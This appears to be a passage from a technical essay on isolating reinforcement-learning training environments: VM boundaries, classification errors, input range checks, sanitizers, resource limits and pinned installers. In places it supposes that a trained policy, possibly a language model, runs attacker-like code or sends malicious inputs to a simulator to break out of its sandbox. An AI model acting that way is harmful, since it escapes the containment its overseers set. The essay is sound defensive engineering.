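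A fleet of virtual machines also needs software images, a program to start and stop the machines, and a network connecting them to the trainer. Somebody has to secure and update all of these. The July attack began with a flaw in a supporting service, so adding services for a pole-balancing task can increase the risk to everything else on the network.

Isolation also takes staff time and machines away from other work. If a cluster has room for 1,000 microVMs and simple games occupy 800, coding tasks that don't fit in the remaining 200 have to wait or run behind a weaker boundary. Developers whose experiments take 51 times as long have a strong reason to try to bypass the rule.

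### The case for one strict rule

The best argument for isolating everything in the same way is that people make mistakes when they classify environments. Suppose a team has 200 environments and misjudges each with a probability of 2%. It should expect four mistakes, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

This can happen easily. For example, the mathematics grader in verl ran the policy's text as code only when the answer was a matrix. Developers also have an incentive to call their own environment a simulator if that makes training faster.

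Even a correct classification can become outdated when someone adds a tool or updates a package. A strict rule keeps working after such a change. It also simplifies audits, because the reviewer can test one configuration instead of reading the code of 200 environments.

The team can put the whole training job, including the trainer and all its simulators, inside one virtual machine and still follow a strict isolation rule. Actions then stay inside the boundary, and only occasional logs and saved policies cross it. One 500-microsecond crossing per second adds 0.05% to the running time, and a minute of start-up adds 0.6% to a 2.8-hour run. If the virtual machine is nested and runs 10% slower, the run takes about 3.1 hours, compared with 5.9 days when every action crosses the boundary. A simulator that needs a GPU can keep its design, because the team can assign the whole GPU to the virtual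 machine.

This boundary protects the host and other teams' work, but it doesn't protect the trainer from the environment. That poses little risk for Cart Pole, whose policy is a small network that the team can retrain in a few hours. The risk is much greater if a mathematics grader is misclassified, because the policy's code would then run beside the weights of a language model.

Strict isolation slows training least where a mistake would be most dangerous. Environments that accept text are the easiest to misjudge, but their policies are usually language models, which are so slow that the time spent crossing a sandbox boundary matters little. A sensible default is therefore to give every environment that accepts text or files its own sandbox, unless a trace shows that it doesn't need one. Environments that accept only fixed arrays of numbers are much less likely to be misjudged, so they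 can share a boundary around the whole job, though they still need a trace.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for training a language model. All the environments run under gVisor, and those that execute code also get a separate sandbox for each session, with restricted network access. *AgentEvolver* (2025) instead avoids container-based sandboxes to reduce overhead. That is reasonable for numeric simulators, but environments that run the policy's code would need another boundary.

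The strict rule is still the better choice when nobody has time to trace the environments, or when they come from outside the team and change often. If a trace takes an engineer two hours and isolation adds 13% to a $100 training run, isolating the environment is cheaper than proving that it doesn't need isolation. The strict rule is also better when the training job holds valuable weights or credentials that the team can't move elsewhere, or when a policy with strong hacking skills sends large or complicated inputs to a simulator written in C. In all these cases, putting many environments behind one boundary and batching their actions keeps the slowdown small.

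### Minimum protection for a numeric simulator

A fast simulator usually runs in the same process as the trainer, so any isolation has to cover the whole training job. The job should run under an unprivileged account that can write only to its own results folder. It should hold no credentials and, if possible, have no network access.

Input checks should run on every action. PufferLib checks the shape of the data only in the first batch, which Suárez says catches nearly all user errors without slowing training. But this can't catch an invalid number that appears after a million steps. Checking that a number is in the allowed range takes a few nanoseconds, and a GPU can check a whole array of actions at once. Common clipping functions leave NaN unchanged, so clipping alone isn't enough. If a check fails, the job should save the action and stop, since the failure probably points to a bug in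 the policy's code.

Simulators written in C also need tests for memory errors. PufferAI recommends running new environments with an address sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This is particularly useful in PufferLib, which stores the observations, actions and rewards of thousands of environments side by side, so an indexing error in one environment could change another's reward. The sanitizer slows programs down, so developers use it for testing and turn it off for training. The tests should include the largest and smallest allowed actions as well as random ones.

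Limits on memory and time keep a fault from affecting other jobs. The operating system can cap the job's memory somewhat above its normal peak, and each rollout should have a maximum number of steps, as in Cart Pole. A separate program should stop the job if no batch finishes within, say, a minute, because a simulator stuck in an endless loop can't enforce its own time limit.

The team should also pin its dependencies, including the installer. PufferLib's quick installation command downloads a script from a branch of the project's code and runs it immediately. The developers can change that branch at any time, so the same command may run different code on different days. It is safer to download one fixed version, read the script, and install from that copy on every machine.
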